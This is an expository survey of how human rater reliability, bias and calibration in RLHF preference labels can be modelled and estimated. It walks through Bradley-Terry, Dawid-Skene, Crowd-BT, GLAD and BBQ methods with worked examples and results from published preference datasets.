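# Rater reliability and bias in human preference labels, and how rater weights change as the model improves

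## Preference labels, reward models and the properties of a rater

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better, or that the two tied. Some labels also record how much better. Companies that build language models collect many of these labels and train on them, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Comparisons suit tasks that have no answer key. Nobody can write a rule for scoring clarity or kindness, but most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer or which of two replies has the kinder tone. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert notes that people can do this long before they could write the better answer themselves.

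The people who give the labels, called raters, differ in how they judge answers. One might read both answers to the end, while another skims and picks the longer one. Training usually treats their labels alike, but a developer who could tell these raters apart might give some more weight than others. Research on rater weights covers how to do that and when it helps. The model that writes the answers also improves over time, so the raters who judged its early answers well may not be the ones who judge its later answers well. Studying these problems requires a fairly exact account of how a label is used after the rater submits it, and terms for the ways a rater can go wrong.

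### From the rater's screen to the policy

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes its rating screen in unusual detail. The rater sees a prompt and two answers, and scores each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. She then picks one of seven options and writes down her reason. Six of the options run from "much better" for the first answer (recorded as −3) to "much better" for the second (+3), with no zero, and the seventh declares both answers invalid. The researchers left out a tie to stop raters from staying neutral. Usually two to four other people rate the same pair in the same way. Other developers use different scales. Lambert shows an eight-point scale without a tie from Anthropic's early work and a five-point scale with a tie from the public leaderboard LMArena.

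The researchers keep the three labels closest to one another, average them and round the result. They discard the pair if those three labels span more than two points (10% of tasks) or if the average rounds to zero (22% of samples). For instance, labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so that pair is discarded. After this filtering, 7,118 pairs remain. Standard training then uses only the direction of each preference, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons in this form.

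The pairs train the reward model. This is a language model with an added layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

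Equal scores give a 50% chance either way. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs, the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the reward model already scores answer A two points above B, a label that favours A gives a loss of 0.13 and hardly changes the scores. A label that favours B gives a loss of 2.13 and changes the scores about seven times as strongly, because the size of the gradient equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. A mistaken label on an easy pair therefore affects the scores more than a correct one. The loss also depends only on differences between scores. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to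 every score leaves all predicted choices unchanged.

Once the reward model is trained, the developer uses it to improve the policy, which is the language model itself. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score highly. No rater reads these answers, so what the raters got right or wrong now affects the policy through the reward model, which was fitted to their labels.

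Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy without a separate reward model. If a policy is trained to maximise reward with a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model, the best possible policy determines the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, r(x, y) equals τ·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that this policy and the reference model give to answer y for prompt x, and τ sets the size of the penalty. The prompt term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can replace r with this expression in the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on chosen and rejected answers. The raters' labels therefore enter through the same logistic formula as they do when training a reward model.

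### Where the rater's name disappears

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the data that the standard method uses as a prompt, two answers, and a +1 or −1 for the choice. The data has no field for who chose, so swapping only the raters' names between two rows changes neither the loss nor the trained reward model.

The omission implies an assumption about raters that Sun and colleagues make explicit. In their derivation, each answer has a true value. A rater adds her own error to each value and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between her two errors is drawn afresh for each comparison from the standard logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. Sun and colleagues call these errors biases, but most people would call them noise because they are drawn afresh each time. A rater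 who always favours long answers makes errors that depend on length, and these do not average out over her labels. The derivation also does not allow one rater to be noisier than another, since everyone's errors have the same spread. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, identifies the same assumption, that all raters share one preference mechanism.

Ignoring such differences can shrink the gap a reward model learns between two answers. Suppose half the labels come from a careful rater who picks the better of two answers 88% of the time, and half from someone who clicks at random. In the pooled labels, the better answer wins 69% of the time. A reward model fitted to plenty of these labels will score the two answers 0.80 apart, whereas the careful rater's labels alone would have put them 2 apart. Without rater names, the pooled data can't distinguish this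 pair of raters from two mediocre ones.

### A choice model for one rater

To put the rater back, give each one a formula. Let answer A be the one in the first position on the screen. Then

P(rater j picks A) = σ(β_j·Δq + b_j·Δf + c_j)

Here Δq is the quality gap, the true quality of A minus that of B, and Δf is the difference in a surface feature such as length. The coefficient β_j is the rater's reliability, or how closely her choices follow the quality gap. The coefficient b_j is her bias, the steady pull of the surface feature on her choices. The term c_j is her lean toward the first position, or toward the second if c_j is negative. This lean is also a bias in the broad sense of a steady pull toward something other than quality. If every rater has β_j = 1 and b_j = c_j = 0, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model with true quality as the score.

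In one example, answer A is shown first, is better than answer B by one unit and is 200 words shorter. The rater has reliability 1, a bias of 0.5 per extra hundred words and a bias of 0.2 toward the first position. The sum is 1 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.2, so she picks the better answer 55% of the time. Without the two biases, she would pick it 73% of the time. If the answers swap positions, the quality and length terms change sign but the position term does not, and she picks the better answer 45% of the time.

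We can use that asymmetry to find c_j, and it is also why a lopsided total is weak evidence for c_j. In the data of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that raters may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have written the second answer more often. Showing the same pairs in both orders could have distinguished between these explanations.

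Reliability has no absolute unit in this formula, because doubling every rater's β_j and halving every quality gap leaves all the probabilities unchanged. β_j is meaningful only for comparing raters on a common set of answers. A rater's accuracy, the share of comparisons they get right, depends on the quality gap as well as on the rater. An unbiased rater with β_j = 1 is right 88% of the time when the gap is 2 and 62% of the time when it is 0.5.

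This model is meant for explanation, and real raters may depart from it in several ways. Researchers commonly give each rater a "rationality" parameter like β_j, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* objects that a single number, fixed across all contexts, captures too little about a person. A rater may judge cooking advice well but tax advice badly. A rater may also like detail but become irritated past a thousand words, which a linear term in length cannot express. Apart from the position lean, the model gives each rater one private score per answer, so it rules out a steady preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. Lambert lists such cycles, along with drift over time and sensitivity to framing, among the ways human preferences break the axioms of utility theory.

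In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) attributed labelling errors to the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the person and momentary lapses. They fitted this model to data from a task related to preference labelling, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and counted any departure from the consensus as an error. The log-odds of an error varied most between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.30 between people and 0.22 between trials. Items flagged as ambiguous had about nine times the odds of an error, but some of this effect is automatic because the researchers built the flag from the labels themselves.

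### Reliability, bias and calibration, and two things easily taken for them

Calibration is how closely a rater's choices, scores or stated confidence match the actual quality gaps. A well-calibrated rater says "much better" when the gap is large and "slightly better" when it is small, and when she reports being 80% sure, she is right about 80% of the time. A reliable rater can still be poorly calibrated. For example, two raters may pick the same winner on every pair, but one may call each win slight while the other calls each win large.

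This matters when training uses the strength of a label. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried multiplying each pair's loss by its recorded strength, so that "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". This method did best among their Bradley-Terry reward models trained from scratch, scoring 92.7% on the benchmark RewardBench against 91.5% for the plain loss. But it also gives more influence to raters who often choose "much better", whether or not they are right more often. In the same data, 93.4% of strong preferences coincided with a difference of three or four points in the helpfulness scores. Since raters also gave those scores, the figure shows that the two scales moved together but doesn't establish whether either tracks quality.

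Reliability, bias and calibration all refer to true quality, which nobody observes. Researchers therefore often report two other quantities that don't require right answers, but both are easy to overinterpret. One is self-consistency, which is how often a rater makes the same choice when shown the same comparison again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for preferences they had first called strong and 58.6% for slight ones.

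The choice model helps interpret that number. If a rater has a usual side on each comparison and takes it with probability p each time, she will match herself with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% then corresponds to p = 0.8, so about one choice in five goes against her usual side. (This ignores people who moved to "about the same" on the second round, which also counted as a change.) The sample is small enough that chance alone could put the overall rate anywhere between about 57% and 79%. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also easily be due to chance, although the researchers relied on it when they dropped the slight ones from their training data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 44 cases from a larger dataset in which one person scored an identical answer to an identical prompt 15 to 90 points apart on a hundred-point scale.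 Because the search was for gaps of at least 15 points, these cases show that such gaps occur but not how often.

The other quantity is agreement with other raters. Most estimates of reliability start from it, and what it can establish depends on why the raters agree.

A rater who always picks the longer answer has a β_j of zero and a very large b_j. She will match her own earlier labels perfectly, however long the gap, and agree perfectly with anyone who has the same habit. If the longer answer happens to be better in 60% of the pairs, she will be right 60% of the time without reading either answer. Neither self-consistency nor a good agreement rate would reveal her bias. Detecting it requires looking at pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

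A rater who mixes up the buttons, pressing "first" when he means "second" and vice versa, changes the sign of every term in his formula. If he judges with a reliability of 2, his labels show a β_j of −2, so on a pair one unit apart he records the better answer 12% of the time. He is as self-consistent as a rater with β_j = +2, and his labels carry as much information, because a developer who knew about the mix-up could reverse them all. A rater who always presses the left button, however, has a large c_j, and his labels carry no information about the answers. A developer can detect the reversed rater because he agrees with the others much less often than chance would predict, provided that most of them use the buttons correctly.

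A careful rater may have minority tastes. She reads everything, would make the same choices next week, and likes terse answers where most people want explanation. She looks unreliable, or biased toward brevity, when measured against a single scale of quality built from everybody's choices, but she is excellent by her own scale. Chew and colleagues model this by giving each person a private truth, which is the shared value of an item plus that person's stable deviation from it. In their sentence data, changing the standard reversed the result. When they counted a label as an error only if the same person later rejected it, the variation between items almost vanished (0.05) and the variation between people rose to 1.19.

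So b_j is a bias only relative to a decision about what counts as quality. For the rater who picks length without reading, that decision is easy. For the one who values brevity it is a question about whose preferences the policy should serve, which no amount of repeated testing settles. (Differences of value between raters have a section of their own below.)

### Three datasets, and who stands behind each label

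Estimating β_j, b_j and c_j requires many labels from the same identifiable person. Only some public datasets make this possible. Three public datasets appear often in this literature.

MultiPref has the most convenient design. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 10,461 pairs, each labelled four times, from a pool of 227 raters, with half of the labels coming from experts. The dataset includes rater identifiers, so one can collect each person's labels (184 on average) and compare them with the three other labels on each pair. The *ResponseRank* method uses the identifiers to rank comparisons by strength of preference, based on signals such as response time. It can rank only within one rater's labels, because four seconds may be fast for one rater and slow for another.

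HelpSteer2 is the NVIDIA dataset behind the screen described above. Wang, Dong and colleagues engaged about 1,000 raters in the United States through the company Scale AI, with an average of 3.41 raters per sample. The public data do not identify the raters, so *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) had to estimate reliability using a label's position in the row as a stand-in for the person. Scores did differ between the stand-ins, and the method still improved training. But the first labels in two rows may come from different people, so the method estimates the reliability of a column in the data, not of an individual rater.

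PRISM gives the most detail about individual raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Every rating is linked to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile of the participant. Participants rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. Because they wrote their own prompts, two people rarely judged the same answers. This makes PRISM good for studying how one person uses a scale but poor for checking that person's ratings against others'.

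Even when labels carry rater identifiers, the number of labels per person limits how precisely each rater can be measured. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 raters in five countries made a median of 67 comparisons each. If a rater's true accuracy is 75%, a test on 67 comparisons with known answers would estimate it only to within about ten percentage points.

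### How often raters agree

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairly typical recent level of agreement. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared long research reports written by language models, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here kappa is (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.428. It varied by subject, from 0.503 for law and regulation down to 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. The researchers deliberately kept only the two best reports for each question, and close pairs are harder to agree on.

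Raw agreement percentages from different studies are hard to compare because chance agreement depends on the number of options. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four options. All three agreed on 39.18% of items and exactly two agreed on 52.54%, giving an average pairwise agreement of 57%. Correcting for uniform guessing among four options gives 0.42, almost the same as the corrected value for the 71% result, although the raw percentages are far apart. *TaP* (2025) found agreement near 80% between people on 300 prompts with three options, above the 60 to 75% range it uses for comparison.

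Agreement is lower in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version that penalises opposite strong preferences more than small differences. By their definition of divergence, which leaves out pairs where every rater called a tie or had only a slight preference, raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

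Published agreement figures can also reflect how the data was filtered more than how consistent the raters were. For the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues report a kappa of 0.465 at first collection and 0.791 in the finished dataset. Clearer guidelines account for some of the rise. The team also removed raters who often disagreed with the rest, kept the three most similar scores for each answer, and dropped samples where the remaining scores still differed widely. This filtering removed about half of all annotations. Similar steps raised the kappa for the project's preference labels from 0.489 to 0.878. The initial figures are the better guide to how unselected raters perform.

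The 71.4% agreement between experts does not establish a practical ceiling for models trained on such labels, although Lv and colleagues treat it as one and compare their own system's 65.68% with it. If every expert is right equally often and their mistakes are independent, two of them agree 71.4% of the time when each is right 83% of the time. A model that always found the better report would then match a single expert on 83% of pairs, and the majority of three on about 92%. These figures depend on the mistakes being independent. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes, 71.4% agreement is compatible with a much lower accuracy. For example, two raters who both always pick the longer report agree every time.

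## Estimating reliability when the right answer is unknown

The estimate that two experts who agree 71.4% of the time are each right about 83% of the time assumes that their mistakes are independent and that they are equally accurate. If a third person judges the same comparisons, the second assumption is unnecessary, because the three pairwise agreement rates are enough to work out each person's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers.

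### Three raters and three agreement rates

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all compare the same large set of answer pairs, with no ties allowed. Each is right with a fixed probability p, and an error by one of them on a pair makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p_j·p_k + (1 − p_j)(1 − p_k)

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p_j − 1)(2p_k − 1)

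We define a rater's edge over guessing as u = 2p − 1. It is 0 for a rater who guesses at random and 1 for a rater who never errs.

Suppose Ana agrees with Ben on 58% of pairs and with Cleo on 58%, while Ben and Cleo agree on 52%. If a rater's edge is twice their accuracy minus 1, the product of Ana's and Ben's edges is 0.16, the product of Ana's and Cleo's is also 0.16, and the product of Ben's and Cleo's is 0.04. The square of Ana's edge is the product of the first two numbers divided by the third, or 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64. Her edge is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy 0.9. Ben and Cleo each have an edge of 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2, so each is right 60% of the time. This would not work with only Ana and Ben, because an agreement rate of 58% fits two raters with accuracies of 0.7 just as well as it fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6.

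The arithmetic is exact, but it needs a lot of data. Even with a thousand shared comparisons, chance moves the agreement between Ben and Cleo by about 1.6 percentage points either way. If they happened to agree on 54% of pairs instead of 52%, Ana's estimated accuracy would fall to 78%, and if they agreed on 51%, it would rise to an impossible 107%. Real datasets have far fewer shared comparisons. In MultiPref, two given raters share an average of only 2.4, which is too few to estimate an agreement rate. The information is spread across each rater's many partners, so using it requires a method that fits all the raters at once.

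Independence between raters' errors matters even more than sample size. If Ben and Cleo agree on 70% of pairs because they both lean toward long answers, and everything else is unchanged, the same arithmetic gives an estimated accuracy of 82% for each of them and 63% for Ana. Shared errors like this can distort the estimates from every method in this section.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard method for fitting all raters at once comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the error rates of individual observers who contribute to patient records, when the patient's true response is unavailable. Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each possible truth and one column for each possible response. The entry π_j(t, l) is the probability that rater j records l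 when the truth is t.

For preference labels without ties, the truth is either "first answer better" or "second answer better", and the matrix has two free numbers per rater. Suppose a rater records "first" 90% of the time when the first answer is better and 40% of the time when the second is. Her label "first" multiplies the odds that the first answer is better by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while her label "second" multiplies the odds that the second is better by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Because she leans toward the first position, her labels are more informative when they go against it. A rater who always records "first" has two identical rows, so his labels leave the odds unchanged. The matrix grows with the number of options. A six-step strength scale like the one in HelpSteer2-Preference needs 30 free numbers per rater, which is a lot to estimate from a couple of hundred labels.

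Dawid and Skene estimate both the true labels and the raters' confusion matrices with expectation-maximisation (EM). The algorithm alternates between using Bayes' rule to estimate the true labels from the current matrices and re-estimating the matrices by counting each rater's labels against those estimates.

- In the expectation step, the current matrices give a probability for each possible truth of each pair. For pair i, the probability of truth t is proportional to ρ_t, the overall share of pairs with that truth, times π_j(t, l_ij) for every rater j who labelled the pair, where l_ij is that rater's label.
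- In the maximisation step, those probabilities serve as fractional counts. The new π_j(t, l) is the total probability of truth t over the pairs where rater j recorded l, divided by the total over all the pairs she labelled. The new ρ_t is the average probability of t over all pairs.

For example, Ana prefers answer A in one pair, while Ben and Cleo prefer B. Their accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 respectively. If neither answer is favoured beforehand, the odds that A is better are 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4. The expectation step therefore gives A a probability of 80%, although the majority chose B. The maximisation step then credits Ana with 0.8 of a correct judgement for this pair, and Ben and Cleo with 0.2 each.

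The procedure usually starts from each option's share of the votes. This puts Ana at 0.72 and the other two at 0.70, since each rater's own vote counts in her favour. Later rounds widen the gap, but very slowly in this case. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". Even with unlimited labels from these three people, six rounds reach only about 0.75 for Ana and 0.65 for the others, and coming within a percentage point of the true values takes a few hundred. More raters per pair usually speed it up. No round makes the recorded labels less probable under the model, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better only than those close to it.

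Slides from a 2021 tutorial at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, compare the Dawid-Skene model with a majority vote on real labels for whether one sentence follows from another. The model got 743 items right, or about 93%, three percentage points more than the majority vote. RGPO, which a later section describes, applies the same model to preference labels.

### Crowd-BT, and two ways of being unreliable

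Dawid-Skene treats every comparison as a separate question with a right answer. It has no notion of a near tie, and labels that put A above B and B above C tell it nothing about A and C. Combining rater accuracy with the Bradley-Terry model repairs both. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, did this for problems like ranking search results, and called the method Crowd-BT. Each item has a score s, and rater j reports the preference that the Bradley-Terry model produces with probability η_j and its reverse otherwise:

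P(rater j picks A) = η_j·σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − η_j)·σ(s_B − s_A)

At η = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At η = 0.5 the probability is one half whatever the scores, so the rater's labels do not affect the fitted scores. At η = 0 every label counts as its opposite, so a rater who always mixes up the buttons is as informative as a perfect one. Chen and colleagues fit the model by alternately updating the scores with the η values fixed and the η values with the scores fixed.

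A rater with low reliability β in the choice model has trouble seeing small differences but gets obvious pairs right, while a rater with a low value of the parameter η makes mistakes at the same rate however obvious the pair is. The table compares two raters, without other biases, who do equally well on a pair one unit apart.

| Quality gap | Picks the better answer, Crowd-BT with η = 0.8 | Picks the better answer, choice model with β = 0.57 |
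|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54% | 54% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 4 | 79% | 91% |
| 8 | 80% | 99% |

The two raters look the same on close pairs. To tell them apart, a developer has to check whether they still make mistakes on pairs where one answer is plainly better. The distinction also affects how much a single strange label should count. Under the β model, a vote for a much worse answer is nearly impossible, so fitting the model distorts the scores to accommodate that vote, whereas Crowd-BT allows for occasional mistakes even on clear pairs.

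Researchers disagree about whether β or label flipping describes raters better. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use β in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. They argue that label flipping suits crowds with random or hostile workers, while the language models they study as judges rarely behave that way and differ instead in how fine a difference they can resolve. Chen and colleagues had objected to an earlier model of the β type because it describes each rater by a variance, which can't be negative, and so can't tell a random rater from a reversed one. They also tested that model against Crowd-BT. Some 624 people judged which of two texts was harder to read, making 12,728 comparisons in total and at most 40 each, and the researchers checked the resulting order against known reading levels for 491 documents. At the setting where all but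 one of the methods did best or nearly best, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, the variance model 68.6%, and plain Bradley-Terry 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair first gave 66.9%.

The η model won by about one point, but the task had an objective answer and the raters were of fairly high quality, so this is weak evidence for preference labels. Human raters probably misclick occasionally and also miss small differences, and a model could include both parameters if the data had enough obvious pairs to separate them. Neither parameter is a bias term. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, point out that Crowd-BT treats a rater who follows an irrelevant feature as random, with η near 0.5, and discards her labels.

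### Raters who were given harder pairs

Dawid-Skene gives each rater one matrix for all the pairs she sees, so her estimated accuracy depends on which pairs those were. If two unbiased raters both have β = 1, but one labels pairs with a quality gap of 2 and the other labels pairs with a gap of 0.5, they will be right 88% and 62% of the time. Given enough labels from similar raters on each set of pairs, Dawid-Skene will estimate both accuracies correctly. But if both raters later label the same pair, the first one's vote will multiply the odds by 7.4 and the second one's by 1.6, although they are equally good judges.

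A developer could easily make specialists look less accurate than the people who compare holiday itineraries by sending the specialists difficult medical or legal prompts. Assigning pairs at random removes this unfairness without any modelling, but it also gives up the benefit of having specialists.

Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of varying difficulty. The EACL slides note that raters tend to fail on the same hard items, which violates the assumption that their errors are independent once the truth is fixed. For example, if raters have β = 1, and half the pairs have a gap of 2 and half a gap of 0.5, the raters' true average accuracy is 75%. Any two of them agree on 66% of pairs, and from that figure the three-rater calculation gives an accuracy of 78%. It therefore somewhat overestimates every rater's accuracy, and the model becomes too confident about the hard pairs.

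Whitehill, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, put difficulty into the model. Their method, GLAD, was meant for image labels and gives each rater an expertise and each item an ease:

P(rater j is right on item i) = σ(expertise_j × ease_i)

Ease is always positive, and as it approaches zero, every rater's answers approach random guesses. Expertise can be negative, which describes a rater who is usually wrong. EM again fits the model. The expectation step computes the probability of each possible true answer, and the maximisation step adjusts expertise and ease together. A wrong answer now lowers a rater's estimated expertise only slightly if the item divides raters, but a lot if nearly everyone else got it right.

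For preference labels, GLAD is equivalent to the choice model if ease is the size of the quality gap and expertise is β. Both then give σ(β·|Δq|) as the chance that an unbiased rater picks the better answer. GLAD estimates each gap separately, while Crowd-BT and its relatives derive all the gaps from a common set of scores, so comparing A with B also helps to estimate the gap between A and C.

Item difficulty is likely to matter. In the sentence data of Chew and colleagues, the log-odds of an error varied more than twice as much between items as between people. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that Dawid-Skene adjusts for the raters but fails to reproduce the distribution of ratings in real data. They add item effects for difficulty, for how sharply an item separates good raters from bad, and for guessing. These effects introduce one or more extra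 unknowns for every item. With four labels on a pair, an even split might mean that the pair is hard or that two of the raters are poor, and only the raters' labels on other pairs can help tell which. A hard pair that misleads all the raters in the same way will look easy because they agree.

### Raters with few labels

If a rater has labelled ten pairs and matched the consensus on all of them, maximum likelihood estimates that she is perfect, which is probably wrong. The remedy is a prior, which specifies how accuracy is distributed among raters before her labels are considered. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which has the same effect as adding imaginary earlier labels. Chen and colleagues put one on η in a version of Crowd-BT that updates after each label. A Beta(15, 5) prior adds 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so a rater who gets 9 out of 10 gold items right has an estimated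 accuracy of 80%. If she gets 90 out of 100 right, the estimate rises to 87.5%.

The number of imaginary labels in the prior should depend on how much raters' true accuracies differ. If they average 75% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the matching prior is equivalent to 74 labels. For a rater with 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, the estimate would then depend slightly more on the pool than on her own record. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the prior is equivalent to about 18 labels, and her own record makes up 79% of the estimate. These figures assume that the right answers are known. When raters are scored against the consensus instead, each label is weaker evidence about the rater, and the prior matters more.

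Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, built such priors into a Bradley-Terry model with rater quality, which they call BBQ. In their description, a rater makes a proper Bradley-Terry judgement with some probability and otherwise flips a fair coin:

P(rater j picks A) = u_j·σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − u_j)/2

This is the Crowd-BT formula with η = (1 + u)/2, so u is again the rater's edge over guessing. But BBQ restricts u to between 0 and 1, so η can't fall below one half. If a rater has the buttons reversed, u ends up near zero and BBQ ignores their labels, which Crowd-BT would have flipped and used.

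The restriction helps to give simple EM updates. In the expectation step, each label gets a probability g that it was a proper judgement and not a coin flip:

g = u·y / (u·y + (1 − u)/2)

where y is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the rater made. For a rater with u = 0.8, a choice the current scores make 90% likely has g = 0.88, and one they make 10% likely has g = 0.44. In the maximisation step, an item's score depends on its wins, each counted as g instead of 1, relative to the number and strength of the opponents it met. The rater's new u, under the Beta(10, 2) prior that Aczel and colleagues use, is

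u = (sum of g over her n labels + 9) / (n + 10)

A rater with no labels therefore starts at 0.9. Suppose a rater clicks at random on pairs where a proper judgement would be right 90% of the time, and happens to be right on exactly half. His estimated u is 0.53 after 36 labels and 0.19 after 360, whereas maximum likelihood would put it at zero in both cases. Raters in the study's own crowdsourced data averaged about 36 comparisons each. With that few labels, the prior limits how much bad luck lowers a careful rater's u, but it also keeps a careless rater's u too high.

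Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with Crowd-BT and a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model with no rater terms. They redrew the raters of each dataset at random up to 10,000 times, refitted the models, and counted how often the top-ranked item matched the winner in a reference ranking. On a new set of image-compression comparisons with 112 raters, BBQ found the reference winner 99.3% of the time, against 85.5% for Crowd-BT and 75.3% for the model without rater terms. Among the 62 raters who had not been screened, the rates were 61.4%, 32.4% and 23.6%. Among the 50 screened raters, all three methods scored above 97%. The researchers conclude that modelling rater quality adds little when all the raters are good, and that BBQ needs several raters and many comparisons from each to tell the raters apart.

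These gains are narrower than they appear. They concern only the winner, and agreement over the whole ranking hardly differed between methods (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.921 for all three on the full image set). Adding rater terms raised the score from 97.4% to 98.5% on one of the two language datasets, while every method scored 100% on the other. For four of the eight datasets, the reference was the ranking from the full data, so the test measured stability and not correctness. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the image study with the largest gains, as the paper discloses.

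The choice of prior also mattered. A Beta(200, 2) prior, which assumes almost all raters are nearly perfect, cut the score on the full image set to 80.1%. On a smaller image dataset, scores ranged from 58.6% to 85.9% across the Beta priors tested. The datasets also differ from reward-model training data, in which an answer often appears in just one pair. They rank between 6 and 30 systems, with at least 70 comparisons per system.

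### What labels alone cannot settle

For Ana, Ben and Cleo, accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 give the same three agreement rates as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, because changing the sign of every edge leaves the product of any two unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether the raters are mostly right, or whether every true preference is the reverse and each rater is wrong as often as we thought she was right. Every method resolves this ambiguity by assumption. BBQ forbids negative edges, Xu and colleagues require every β to be positive, and a Dawid-Skene fit that starts from vote shares usually ends at the solution where most raters are right.

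Chen and colleagues simulated what happens when that assumption fails. They had 100 raters of varying quality label 400 pairs drawn from 100 items, with ten labels per pair. When average rater accuracy was 67%, Crowd-BT ordered 86.9% of item pairs correctly, against 80.0% for plain Bradley-Terry. When average accuracy was 33%, Crowd-BT initially treated every rater as perfect and ordered only 10.9% of pairs correctly, nearly reversing the true ranking. Plain Bradley-Terry ordered 17.1% correctly. Starting instead from each rater's accuracy on five gold items raised Crowd-BT to 89.7%. Five items give very little information about any one rater, but across 100 raters they are more than enough to tell whether the ranking is reversed. The simulated raters erred at the same rate on easy and hard pairs, as Crowd-BT roughly assumes, so the accuracy figures are probably optimistic.

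Labels don't fix the units either, since multiplying all scores by a positive constant and dividing all reliabilities by it changes no choice probability. Xu and colleagues prove that if every β is positive, the choice probabilities determine the β model's parameters except for this rescaling and a shift of all scores. Researchers settle both by convention, such as making the scores sum to zero and the logarithms of the reliabilities sum to zero. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, note that with a single judge, reliability can't be separated from the scores. If all the items are equally good, reliability doesn't affect the choice probabilities, so no number of labels will reveal it. Comparing β values across two datasets requires some raters or items in common.

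A more practical obstacle is the design of preference data. To identify each judge's own scores, *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its main analysis that a chain of that judge's comparisons links every item to every other. This is easy to arrange in a tournament between thirty chatbots, but a preference dataset usually consists of thousands of unconnected pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt. If each pair has several labels, a Dawid-Skene or GLAD model can still be fitted. With only one label per pair, the raters' reliability can't be estimated, because a model that gives each pair its own quality gap can fit any label perfectly by making the gap large enough, and so fits a careful rater and one who flips a coin equally well.

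The way around this is a shared score function, such as a reward model that scores all answers from their text. The function then determines the gaps, and a rater whose choices it predicts badly gets a low reliability estimate. RE-PO, discussed later, estimates reliability from single labels in a similar way, using the model being trained. But the developer is then measuring agreement with the function. If most raters favour longer answers, the function will learn to favour them too, and a careful rater who doesn't will appear unreliable.

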